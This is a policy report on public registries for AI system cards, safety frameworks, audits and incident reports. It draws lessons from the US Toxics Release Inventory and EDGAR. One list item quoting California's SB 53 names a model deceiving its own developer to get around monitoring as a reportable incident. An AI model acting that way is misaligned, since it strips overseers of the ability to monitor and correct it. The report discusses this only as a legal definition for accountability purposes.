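# Public registries for AI model documentation, evaluations and incident reports

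## What an AI registry would hold and how public reporting is meant to work

A registry of AI documentation is a central collection of the documents that AI developers write about their models, kept under set rules by a public body or another third party. If anyone can read the documents, including old and withdrawn versions, the registry is also a public archive. Developers of the most capable models ("frontier" developers) already publish many such documents, but mostly on their own websites, where they can edit or delete them. The policy question is whether governments should require them to file in one permanent public archive, and whether that would make the companies more accountable. Much of the useful evidence on both questions comes from public registers that the United States already runs for factories' toxic releases, company accounts and clinical trials.

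Five years after a company releases a model, could an outsider find the document that came out with it, the audit of the company's safety work and any incident reports, and see what the company had changed since?

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of AI companies' safety frameworks, the rules that developers publish for handling severe risks from their models. Twelve companies have written one. Zhu got thirty-five files from the companies and fourteen more from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, but could not get three known versions. In nine cases a company had put a changed text at the same address or under the same version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name, though only two of the nine changes were material. Safety frameworks are an easy case because the companies are few and prominent,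 and none of the documents is much more than three years old.

It is harder to see what changed between versions. Companies usually publish some account of a revision, and Zhu checked eight of these accounts against the texts. About 64% of material changes were either missing from the account or covered only by a broad category that didn't clearly state what had changed, and 30% were missing altogether. Language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

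Even a surviving document may not describe the model in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published tests. Companies can change filters, hidden instructions or the routing of requests without changing the model's public name, so an archive of documents alone would not let outsiders confirm this.

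### The documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The older term is model card. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, distinguishes a card for a single model from a card for the whole product around it, but the distinction between the names has since blurred. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must post a "transparency report" on its website no later than the model's release, and a system card meets this requirement. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results,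 and how far outsiders took part.

Those tests are evaluations, which check what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer or an outside group runs them, usually before release. The public mostly sees the results as a summary in the system card. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the test conditions and any softened or withheld findings tend to stay with the company.

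The safety framework covers the company's models in general. SB 53 requires large developers to write one, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must post the new text and a justification within 30 days.

In an audit, an independent party checks whether the developer did what it promised or what the law requires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", because much of what matters for safety is legitimately secret and hard for a lay reader to interpret. Illinois is the first state to require audits. According to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028. Under the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the developer has 30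 days after receiving the auditor's report to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The redacted copy leaves out trade secrets or details that would endanger security.

Incident reports go somewhere else. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
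- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The Illinois Senate text allows 72 hours. Both exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the public gets at most an annual summary with names removed. Both are therefore designed so that the answer to the five-year question is no for incident reports.

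### Five properties of a register

Registers of such documents differ in five respects, and a register can have any one of these properties without the others.

1. Filing is mandatory.
2. Copies are central: a third party holds them in one place.
3. Records are permanent, including old and withdrawn versions.
4. Formats are comparable, so that a reader can set one company's entry beside another's.
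5. Somebody other than the filer checks the contents.

California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish documents on their own websites, but there is no central copy and little permanence. The only retention period in its publication rules is for redacted passages, which the company must keep for five years. The Internet Archive is central and fairly permanent, but no company has to file with it, and it misses some material.

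Comparing AI documentation depends on structured data, meaning information in fixed fields that a computer can match up. In free text, the writer chooses what to mention. The NTIA gives the example of Meta, whose card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, including 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. Readers of the second card cannot tell whether Meta had less to report or chose to leave details out.

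Lawmakers most easily forget the need for checking, and food labels show what happens without it. The labels are mandatory and have a standard format, but when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents this history as a warning to people who want "nutrition facts" for AI.

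The Illinois Senate text goes further than California's on two of the five. It requires a yearly outside audit and calls for machine-readable risk summaries, though it doesn't prescribe common fields. The company would still publish the audit report on its own site and send the state a redacted copy.

### What counts as accountability

A workable definition of accountability is that someone can find a failure and impose consequences for it. A regulator, court, customer or newspaper might do this, and the consequences might be a fine, a lost contract or bad press. Shen and colleagues take a similar view when they argue that transparency is useful only to the extent that others can audit and enforce it.

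A permanent record of companies' statements would help California enforce SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. To win such a case, the attorney general has to show what the company stated on a given date. If the company has since replaced the page, someone else needs to have kept the old version.

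### How disclosure might change behaviour

Governments often use disclosure policies, and the US federal government alone adopted 133 of them between 1996 and 2005, according to a count in The American Prospect's *sunlight solution*. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the standard account of how they work, the "action cycle". People see the information, understand it and change what they buy, where they invest or whom they complain to. The company notices, works out why, and improves. The cycle fails if any step fails, and in AI it may fail because customers lack choice. Shen and colleagues note that if nearly every developer trains on whatever it can scrape from the web, a customer who dislikes the practice has nowhere else to go.

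Weil and colleagues cite research in which some chemical companies, once they had to disclose their toxic pollution, took steps to cut it before the public and press responded. Perhaps managers had never seen their company's totals in one place, or perhaps they expected bad press. An AI developer that already runs its own evaluations learns little from filing them, so only fear of how readers would react would push it to act early.

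Regulators, courts and the people a system affects can also use the record without relying on consumers. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure about automated decisions deters bias by exposing it and lets people challenge the basis of a wrong decision about them.

Researchers, meanwhile, look for patterns that no single filing shows. Zhu, for example, found that 230 of 306 traced changes to commitments in safety frameworks weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it into another document. One company's latest text would not have shown this, and Zhu had to build the archive before doing the study.

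### Reasons for doubt

The bluntest objection to public reporting is that nobody reads the documents. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) examined server logs from 2003 to 2012 for EDGAR, the online archive of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after filing. If investors with money at stake request so few annual reports, a two-hundred-page system card seems unlikely to attract many readers.

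Public reporting may work even if few people read the reports, as long as the right people do. Shen and colleagues propose writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. Unread filings can also contain useful information. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* summarizes research in which positive changes in the wording of company reports predicted unusually good stock returns.

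Companies may also improve their documentation without changing their practices. Weil and colleagues write that requiring hospitals to disclose some aspects of patient safety could discourage them from admitting high-risk patients. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

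There are some signs that companies also present changes to their safety frameworks favorably. They did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. If vague mentions count as announcements, the unannounced shares are almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to describe strengthened commitments in more detail than weakened ones, though Zhu does not infer intent.

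Finally, companies may disclose less. Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest summary can lead to a copyright suit, while breaking the disclosure rule costs at most $2,500 per violation, so a rational developer might prefer to break it. A permanent, searchable archive could make developers more afraid to disclose, since a careless admission would stay on record.

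Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. More than 86% of the wording changes in the company reports that NBER describes were negative in tone, and NBER suggests that firms may have learned to report bad news after successful class actions over hiding it. The effect of lawsuits therefore depends largely on whether the law punishes disclosing bad news more heavily than omitting it.

### A new duty or a new archive

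Evidence from AI alone cannot settle any of this, because the relevant laws are at most a year or two old. The older American registers have run long enough for researchers to measure what companies, investors and regulators did with them, though they do not all provide evidence on the same question.

The Toxics Release Inventory requires US factories to report the chemicals they release. Managers had to produce figures that the public had never had, and often had to work them out for the first time. EDGAR mainly changed access to information, because the SEC used it to put online the financial disclosures that listed companies had owed the government since the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. A finding that factories cut pollution after they began to report is therefore evidence about a new duty to disclose, while a finding about EDGAR is closer to evidence about a new archive for existing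 filings.

An AI registry would partly collect documents that are already public and partly publish new information. California already requires companies to publish system cards and safety frameworks, so for these a registry would do roughly what EDGAR did, and would also preserve the versions that companies now overwrite. This would be unlikely to reproduce any effect the toxics register had by forcing companies to disclose new facts. Incident reports currently go to the state but not to the public, so putting even redacted ones in an open archive would give neighbours, customers and researchers information they have no other reliable way to get.

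## The Toxics Release Inventory: what firms did once they had to report

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed nearly four thousand people within days. Two years later, the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) traces the act to Bhopal and to Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste. Both disasters revealed that residents often didn't know what toxic substances local plants were using, and that their communities weren't ready for an accident.

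Most of the act deals with emergencies. It requires communities to plan for accidental releases, and firefighters, hospitals and police to know where nearby plants keep toxic substances and how to handle them. Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* calls the Toxics Release Inventory a "low-profile provision" of the act. The inventory covers plants' routine releases, which nobody in the United States had systematically recorded before.

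The inventory sets no limit on releases. In 1987, one Massachusetts plant reported releasing just over a million pounds of a single substance without breaking the inventory's rules. A firm breaks them by failing to report or by reporting inaccurately. Regulators hoped that firms would choose to cut their releases once they had to publish the figures.

### What a factory files

A facility has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees or the equivalent in hours, and handles more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), by the consultancy ALL4, gives the equivalent as 20,000 hours of work a year. The facility files a separate form for each chemical by July 1 of the following year. The form lists the pounds released to air, water and land and the pounds sent elsewhere for disposal. Since 1991 facilities have also had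 to report how much waste they recycled, treated or burned for energy. Firms produce the figures themselves, and no independent party verifies them.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then publishes the figures by plant and by chemical. It gave out free paper copies in the early years and now puts the data online. EPA is still adding chemicals to the list. It recently added another PFAS, one of a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and the first reports on it are due in July 2027.

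### How far releases fell

Reported releases have fallen a great deal, though the size of the fall depends on the starting year and the chemicals counted. EPA's *2008 Key Findings* gives the cleanest long comparison because it covers only the chemicals and industries whose reporting rules stayed the same. It shows that releases fell by 65%, or 1.94 billion pounds, between 1988 and 2008. EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* reports a 54% fall over a more recent 25-year period. That was still the agency's latest analysis in January 2026, since EPA had published its 2024 data without analyzing trends.

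Raw totals understate the decline because EPA has since expanded the inventory. According to EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*, more than 22,000 facilities reported nearly 5 billion pounds for 1988. For 2023, EPA counts 21,669 facilities and 3.3 billion pounds, about a third less by weight. In between, EPA added 286 chemicals to the list in 1995 and seven industries, including metal mining, in 1998. Land disposal, largely from metal mines, now makes up about two-thirds of the total.

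Chemical releases have recently risen again, from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.28 billion in 2022 and 3.35 billion in 2023, though the 2023 total was still 21% below the level of a decade earlier (Borst, 2025, *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*).

EPA's *Celebrating 30 years of Citizens' Right-to-Know* (2016) treats the decline in releases as one of the best signs that the program works. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) presents the same trend as proof that industry can grow and protect the environment at once. Neither document separates the effect of disclosure from that of other changes affecting American industry.

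It is hard to tell from the release figures alone what effect the duty to report had, because there are none from before the duty began. Share prices and house prices go back further, so economists have mostly studied those.

### Share prices

EPA published the first data, for 1987, in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether they were news to journalists and investors. Studies of this kind ("event studies") first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then work out how far they departed from that pattern on the day of the news:

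abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b come from the company's own past share prices. If investors already knew about the pollution, or didn't care, the abnormal returns should average roughly zero. Hamilton found that they were negative for companies in the inventory, and more negative for those with larger releases. Investors could have reacted this way because they expected lawsuits or tougher regulation, even if they didn't dislike pollution itself. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with high figures.

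*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) examined whether firms responded when their share prices fell. Those whose shares fell most when the inventory data were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The case that publicity changed behaviour rests heavily on this result, because it links the fall in share price to later cuts in emissions.

I would expect some of that pattern even without a market penalty, and the report's other evidence points the same way.

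Companies with very high initial figures had the most to cut, and some had probably overestimated. Bui and Mayer found that in Massachusetts the amount an area reported in 1987 predicted its later decline better than anything else they measured. Each additional pound reported in 1987 was associated with a further decline of about three-quarters of a pound by 1992.

The share-price results are also disputed. Bui and Mayer report that Bui, in separate work on petroleum companies, thought that Hamilton, and Konar and Cohen, might have miscalculated their standard errors, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Bui found small negative returns for petroleum companies after the first publication only, and these did not differ significantly from the returns of petroleum companies that had nothing to report. That comparison matters because the data on all companies came out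 on the same day, so anything else that hurt industrial shares that day could be mistaken for a reaction to the inventory.

Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, looked at later publications of the inventory, when investors could compare a company with its rivals and its own past. They found significant stock market losses on the day after disclosure from 1990 to 1994. Companies that lost more later released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, and the effect on their total toxic waste was negligible.

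Companies responded to the figure that drew attention by moving waste off site, and total waste hardly changed. This is perhaps the most useful of the share-price findings for anyone designing a registry. Moving waste off site can be an improvement if the receiving plant treats it properly, but it can also just move the problem to another town. Zhu found that AI companies sometimes moved a safety commitment into another document, which suggests that they have similar options.

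*The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that market reactions also varied by industry. Such reactions require a traded share price, which a privately held AI developer doesn't have.

### House prices

If neighbours care about toxic releases, homes should lose value when the inventory reveals more pollution than people expected, and gain value when a local factory cuts back. Bui and Mayer tested this in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes. They built their price indexes from more than 135,000 pairs of successive sales of the same homes, so changes in the mix of houses sold could not distort them.

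Bui and Mayer found no clear effect on house prices when they looked at how prices changed within each area after the inventory data came out. An area that reported about 400,000 pounds more than another saw prices fall by an extra 0.095%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they could rule out an effect above 0.33%. Areas where releases later fell did no better. The main exception was for carcinogens, where one version of the analysis linked a large cut to a price rise of about 0.2% over four years. In 1990, areas with 10% more reported releases did have house prices about 0.14% lower, but areas with factories differ from other areas in many ways, including their housing.

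They also checked whether residents had pushed factories to clean up. If so, releases should have fallen most where people find it easier to organize, such as places with more graduates, higher incomes or more registered voters, but releases did not follow that pattern. Prices in towns with high newspaper readership did not react either.

Mastromonaco (2015), in *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different design. In 2001 EPA tightened the reporting rules for lead, so some existing plants had to report for the first time. Only the public information about these plants changed. Mastromonaco compared the change in home prices near them with the change over the same period for homes that the new listings did not affect (a difference-in-differences design), and found that prices fell near the newly listed plants.

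Other researchers studied the 1998 expansion, when electric utilities, metal mines, coal mines and four other industries had to start reporting. Sanders found that median house prices fell by 2% to 3% in the affected areas after the data came out. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland later found that prices fell near the most toxic plants.

Differences in area and industry may partly explain why these results conflict. Bui and Mayer averaged over whole ZIP codes, and they acknowledge that a smaller area around each plant might show a larger effect. The industries that joined in 1998 were also heavy polluters, so their first reports may have surprised people more. Distance doesn't explain everything, though. Bui and Mayer cite a study of the Philadelphia area that used exact house locations, in which prices closest to the plants rose slightly, if anything, after the first announcement.

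The newest of these papers, *Effects of Environmental Health Risks*, written in 2021 or later, follows 11,143 plants over about two decades. It identifies when an existing plant first reports a carcinogen and compares house values within three miles of the plant with those three to five miles away. This holds the plant's location constant and allows a much larger sample than a single rule change does. But a plant may start reporting because it has started emitting more, so that pollution and information change together. The designs based on the 1998 and 2001 rules separate the two better.

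On balance, the evidence from rule changes seems stronger, and it suggests that people living near a plant learn something from the inventory. But the plant won't necessarily clean up as a result. Bui and Mayer point out that a manufacturer need not care about its neighbours' property values, and may even gain if land for expansion gets cheaper.

### What else could explain the fall

The basic difficulty is that the inventory has no control group. *Regulating Pollution through Information Disclosure* notes that only facilities that must report have release data, so nobody can observe what releases would have been without the program. The original plants all started reporting in the same year, and there are no earlier figures for comparison.

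The later expansions give researchers a comparison group for house prices, which exist whether or not a plant reports. This doesn't work for releases, because a newly covered plant has no reported releases from before it had to report.

The early figures, which Bui and Mayer collected, at least show when the fall took place:

| Year | US releases (billion pounds) | Massachusetts releases (million pounds) | Events |
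|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16.3 | 50.0 | First year that reports cover |
| 1988 | 5.7 | 31.8 | No data public yet |
| 1989 | 4.4 | 26.4 | EPA publishes the 1987 data; Massachusetts introduces its own toxics law |
| 1990 | 3.8 | 22.2 | Congress strengthens the Clean Air Act's rules on toxic air pollutants |
| 1991 | 3.5 | 18.1 | Reporting on recycling and treatment begins |
| 1992 | 3.3 | 15.4 | |

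About 82% of the national decline in reported releases between 1987 and 1992 came in the first year, as did 53% of the decline in Massachusetts. Pressure from people who read the data can't have caused a cut in 1988 releases, because the first figures came out in mid-1989. Some of the early drop probably wasn't a real cut. Companies were still learning to estimate their releases, and Bui and Mayer note that a company might have preferred to overstate its first figure, since correcting it downwards later would look like progress. Such reporting errors can't explain the whole drop, because reported releases rose in more than a third of the Massachusetts areas they studied.

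Output fell too. Massachusetts lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, and a factory that makes less usually pollutes less. The state's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 added its own reporting requirements, so its figures reflect two disclosure laws. Grant and Downey (1995) report in *Regulation through Information* that other states differed widely in how actively they informed residents about local chemicals. Some companies may also have switched to equally toxic chemicals that were not on the list, which Bui and Mayer consider the worst possible outcome for this kind of regulation.

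Ordinary regulation explains more of the later decline. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 told EPA to set emission standards for a long list of toxic air pollutants, many of which were also in the inventory. By EPA's figures, electric utilities cut their air releases by 138 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, 56% of the national reduction. For the years 2005 to 2015, Waste Advantage's *EPA Report Shows Air Emissions of Toxic Chemicals from Industrial Facilities Down* attributes the falls to the shift away from coal, new pollution controls and environmental regulation, and does not list disclosure as a cause.

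Defenders of the inventory can reasonably argue that regulation doesn't easily explain the early drop in releases. Releases fell by about a third between 1988 and 1990, although the older federal standards for hazardous air pollutants had largely failed and the new ones took years to arrive. Plant closures don't explain the long decline either. The number of reporting facilities fell by 22% between 1988 and 2008 while releases fell by 65%, so the average facility released about 55% less. Falling output doesn't explain the more recent decline, since manufacturers' releases fell by 15% between 2014 and 2023 while their contribution to GDP grew by 13%.

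The inventory may also deserve some credit for the fall in releases before publication. Weil and colleagues' evidence that some chemical companies acted before the public did is consistent with managers seeing their own totals for the first time and finding waste that was costing them money. In that case, the duty to measure prompted the cuts, and publication mattered less.

The inventory probably caused some reductions, mainly in its early years and among companies exposed to investors or the press. The 65% figure is certainly not a convincing estimate of their size, and nobody has produced one.

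### Who could act on the data

Fung, Graham and Weil argue that the action cycle works when information becomes part of decisions people already make and reaches them while they are choosing. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles fit this description well, because diners see the grade in the window just before they decide whether to go in, and the owner soon notices if a poor grade keeps customers away.

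The inventory meets these conditions poorly for residents. The first data came out about 18 months after the releases, and people seldom choose a new home. Moving away from a factory is expensive, and the factory may already have lowered the price of the house. Organizing the neighbours takes effort, and each of them can leave the work to someone else. Some groups do organize. EPA's anniversary page quotes the board president of a Minnesota neighbourhood association who relies on the data to identify and measure local problems. But Bui and Mayer searched court cases from 1987 to 1996 and found little sign that anyone had successfully used the data to sue a company over pollution. Most of the cases were about failure to report.

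The unit is also a problem. The main figures are in pounds, and a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. In EPA's 2008 report, releases of the chemicals that EPA could weight for cancer risk fell by 6% in pounds from 2007 but rose by 10% once weighted, largely because of asbestos. Few residents could work out from these figures whether they were safer, since even the weighted one ignores how well a landfill contains the waste, and most of that asbestos went to hazardous-waste landfills.

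Investors were much better placed to use the data. They trade every day and can compare companies on a common scale, and managers watch the share price. Journalists could also use the data easily. Bui and Mayer counted more than 430 reports in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995, and the Los Angeles Times printed a list of the area's leading polluters with names and addresses. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. In Campa's model, companies cut emissions in advance because they fear such coverage, so the press can affect even plants it never writes about.

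Much of this depended on firms reporting numbers in a common format. In an afternoon, a reporter can rank factories by pounds released, but ranking AI developers by their system cards would take expert judgement, because companies choose their own tests and describe them in free text. A registry that only collected system cards would probably be more useful to researchers and courts than to investors or the press.

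Companies in the inventory also had to obey EPA's other rules. Bui and Mayer suggest that residents may have ignored the data because they trusted those rules to protect them, and warn against applying their results where disclosure is the only regulation. AI law in the United States is closer to that situation, since developers write their own safety frameworks under California's SB 53.

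## The Toxics Release Inventory: errors, research use and enforcement

Investors and reporters could react only to the figures that factories filed, and the law doesn't require a factory to measure anything. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, many plants already take measurements to meet another regulation or company policy, and they often use those. A plant without suitable measurements has to make "reasonable estimates".

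Estimates are easy to get wrong. NACWA, an association of public wastewater utilities, lists some common mistakes. Some plants reported the acid they had used to neutralize wastewater as a release, when they should have reported zero. Others counted diluted acid as if it were pure. Both mistakes overstated pollution.

EPA checks the figures mostly without visiting the plants. Plants have had to file electronically since 2013, and the software flags entries that look wrong. After each July deadline, EPA contacts the plants with the biggest changes, the largest releases to air or water, or the highest risk scores. The following spring it looks for oddities, such as a plant that holds a lot of a volatile chemical but reports almost no release to air, or one that files identical figures two years in a row. It also contacts plants that filed the previous year but not the current one.

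Few people check TRI reports on site. EPA has occasionally surveyed sites, but its *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes the surveys as voluntary and confidential. The agency audits only a small number of reports a year, according to a paper by Lori Snyder in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of an EPA workshop.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found the data 99% complete. According to EPA's *TRI Data Considerations*, late forms and corrections changed the national release total for 2021 by only 1.5%. But neither figure measures how accurately plants estimated their releases.

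### Reductions on paper

A reported total can fall because plants pollute less, because they produce less, or because the counting method changed. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) reports a telephone survey that tried to separate these causes by asking plants how much of their reductions came from changes in operations and production.

What counts as a release can determine whether the national total rises or falls. Reported releases rose by 5% in 2002, and environmental groups blamed the Bush administration. Reason Foundation's *Toxic Activism*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, traced the rise to a single copper smelter that had shut down. Dismantling the smelter created waste that the owner had to report, and without that site the national total fell by 3%.

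Two years later the error was in the opposite direction. EPA announced a small fall for 2004, but OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* pointed out that the agency's own analysis attributed the fall mainly to new reporting standards for mines, whose reported pollution dropped by 14%. Without that adjustment, the total rose slightly. OMB Watch, an advocacy group that wanted stronger reporting, made much the same complaint as the earlier critic despite their opposite politics.

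De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compares the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's monitors measured. Large reported drops did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. This suggests that some reported drops may have been inaccurate, but monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, and a monitor too far from a plant may miss a real cut.

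Their second test needs no monitors near the plant. In many sets of natural measurements the first digits follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

share(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers then start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Where the monitor readings for a chemical followed a similar declining pattern, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to follow it too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not. That doesn't prove that anyone lied, since plants that round their estimates could produce the same result.

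Reporting on lead seems to have become more accurate. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found evidence of this using the same digit law, and they treat the improvement as a puzzle in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

### Plants that drop below the threshold

Accurate forms can still give a misleading picture, because a plant files only if it handles enough of a chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for manufacturing or processing and 10,000 pounds for any other use. These thresholds apply to the amount handled, which can be far larger than the amount released.

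Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The plant files, and the public total includes the 2,000 pounds. The next year it processes 24,900 pounds and the same proportion escapes:

2,000 × 24,900 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 1,915 pounds

The plant is now under the 25,000-pound threshold, so it files no report. The public total falls by 2,000 pounds, although pollution falls by only 85. Someone looking at the national database sees that the entry is gone but can't tell whether the plant stopped using the solvent, switched to something worse or dropped just below the threshold. The federal form doesn't record how much of a chemical a plant uses.

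Massachusetts does ask. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act makes plants report the amount used as well as the amount released, and the state's form has an optional question for plants that have stopped reporting a chemical. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these answers to estimate how much pollution had dropped out of sight. (Bennear is the later name of Lori Snyder, whose workshop paper is the working version of the study and gives the method in full.)

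Between 1990 and 1999, Massachusetts plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. They answered the optional question in 1,271 of these cases, and in two-thirds of those the plant still used the chemical, but in amounts below the threshold. For the plants that left the question blank, Bennear predicted the answer from their industry, the year, their past releases and their distance from the threshold.

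Nobody knows how much these plants went on releasing, so the working paper tries three assumptions. The official totals in effect use the first.

| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Change in total releases, 1991–1999 | Change in on-site releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −54% | −71% |
| Declining at the average rate of plants that still report | −36% | −65% |
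| Unchanged from the last report | −31% | −38% |

On the last assumption, which Bennear treats as an upper bound, the threshold accounts for roughly 40% of the reported decline. The published abstract gives this figure as "up to 40%". On the middle assumption, the threshold accounts for about a third of the decline in total releases but only about 9% of the decline in on-site releases. If one counts only the plants that answered the question, the share is at most 15% for total releases and 17% for on-site releases.

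There is some support for the upper bound. In 287 cases, a plant that had dropped below the threshold later rose above it again, and on average it then reported 796 pounds more than in its last report before the drop. But plants that come back are probably growing, and most of the others never returned.

Plants close to the threshold were more likely to drop below it, which is consistent with deliberate avoidance. But plants just above any threshold sometimes fall below it by chance, so these figures do not show that plants aimed for it. The 40% also cannot be applied to the national decline, because Massachusetts plants generally have to report at 10,000 pounds of total use and the federal thresholds are higher.

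Reporting thresholds also distort rankings. Bennear sorted plants into quarters by reported releases, then sorted them again after adding the upper-bound estimate of missing releases. Up to 45% landed in a different quarter. Two-thirds of the plants in the cleanest quarter moved to a worse one, while only a quarter of those in the dirtiest moved to a better one. With the most cautious method, these shares fall to a third of the cleanest plants and 7% of the dirtiest. Lists of the worst polluters are therefore more reliable than companies' claims to be among the cleanest.

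AI laws use thresholds of the same kind. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ computing operations falls just outside California's SB 53, so its developer need not publish the transparency report required for a slightly larger one. A company controls the size of its training run, just as it controls how many pounds a plant processes. An AI registry could at least ask developers that stop filing to explain why, as Massachusetts does, but requiring an answer would be better.

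### What researchers gained

Economists have found a way to use the inventory that avoids most of these problems. *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values* (Currie, Davis and colleagues, 2015) uses it only to identify plants that emit toxic chemicals and ignores the reported pounds. The paper counts a plant as toxic if it filed in any year, so gaps in reporting do not change a plant's classification.

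For the same reason, the inventory cannot show when a plant opened or closed. Currie and colleagues got those dates from confidential Census Bureau records, which they matched to the inventory by name and address. They added house sales from about 1998 to 2005 and 10.9 million births from 1990 to 2002, in Texas, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Florida. More than 1,600 plants opened or closed during the study.

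They first measured how far the pollution travels, to decide which houses to compare. Air monitors showed raised levels of toxic chemicals within about a mile of an operating plant, and no significant effect beyond that. So they used the same difference-in-differences design as Mastromonaco, with homes one to two miles away as the comparison group, since the plant affects jobs and wages there but not air quality.

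House prices within half a mile fell by about 11% after a plant opened, a loss of about $4.25 million for the average opening. Prices did not recover when the plant closed, perhaps because people feared contaminated soil or expected the plant to reopen. Within a mile of an operating plant, the chance that a baby was born weighing less than 2,500 grams rose by roughly 3%. About 7% of the babies in the sample were that small, so the increase was around two extra cases per thousand births.

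Unlike the house-price studies of new listings, Currie and colleagues measured the harm from the plant itself, whether or not anyone had read its filings. Their study is evidence that registers also help researchers, who can link a list of names and places to other records and learn things that the filers never reported and perhaps did not know.

The method relies on the identifiers. Currie and colleagues needed an address for each plant and a list that went back years. The AI equivalent would be a stable name for each model version and a record of where companies deployed it. Without these, nobody could connect a system card to later incidents.

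Other researchers have used only the direction of change in releases. In a paper for the same 2004 workshop, Kraft, Abel and Stephan studied 11,353 plants and counted how many in each state had cut or raised their releases between 1991 and 1997. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had more plants that cut releases. The pattern was much weaker for total waste, which includes what plants recycle and treat. This is only a correlation across 40 states, though it fits the idea that plants respond on the measure that outsiders watch.

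### What pounds cannot show

Figures in pounds leave out exposure as well as toxicity. EPA warns that how much of a chemical reaches people depends on where and how a plant releases it and what happens to it afterwards. According to Snyder's paper, a pound released in downtown Manhattan reaches many more people than a pound released in rural Oklahoma. If airborne chemicals travel only about a mile, residents can learn very little from a county total about the air outside their homes.

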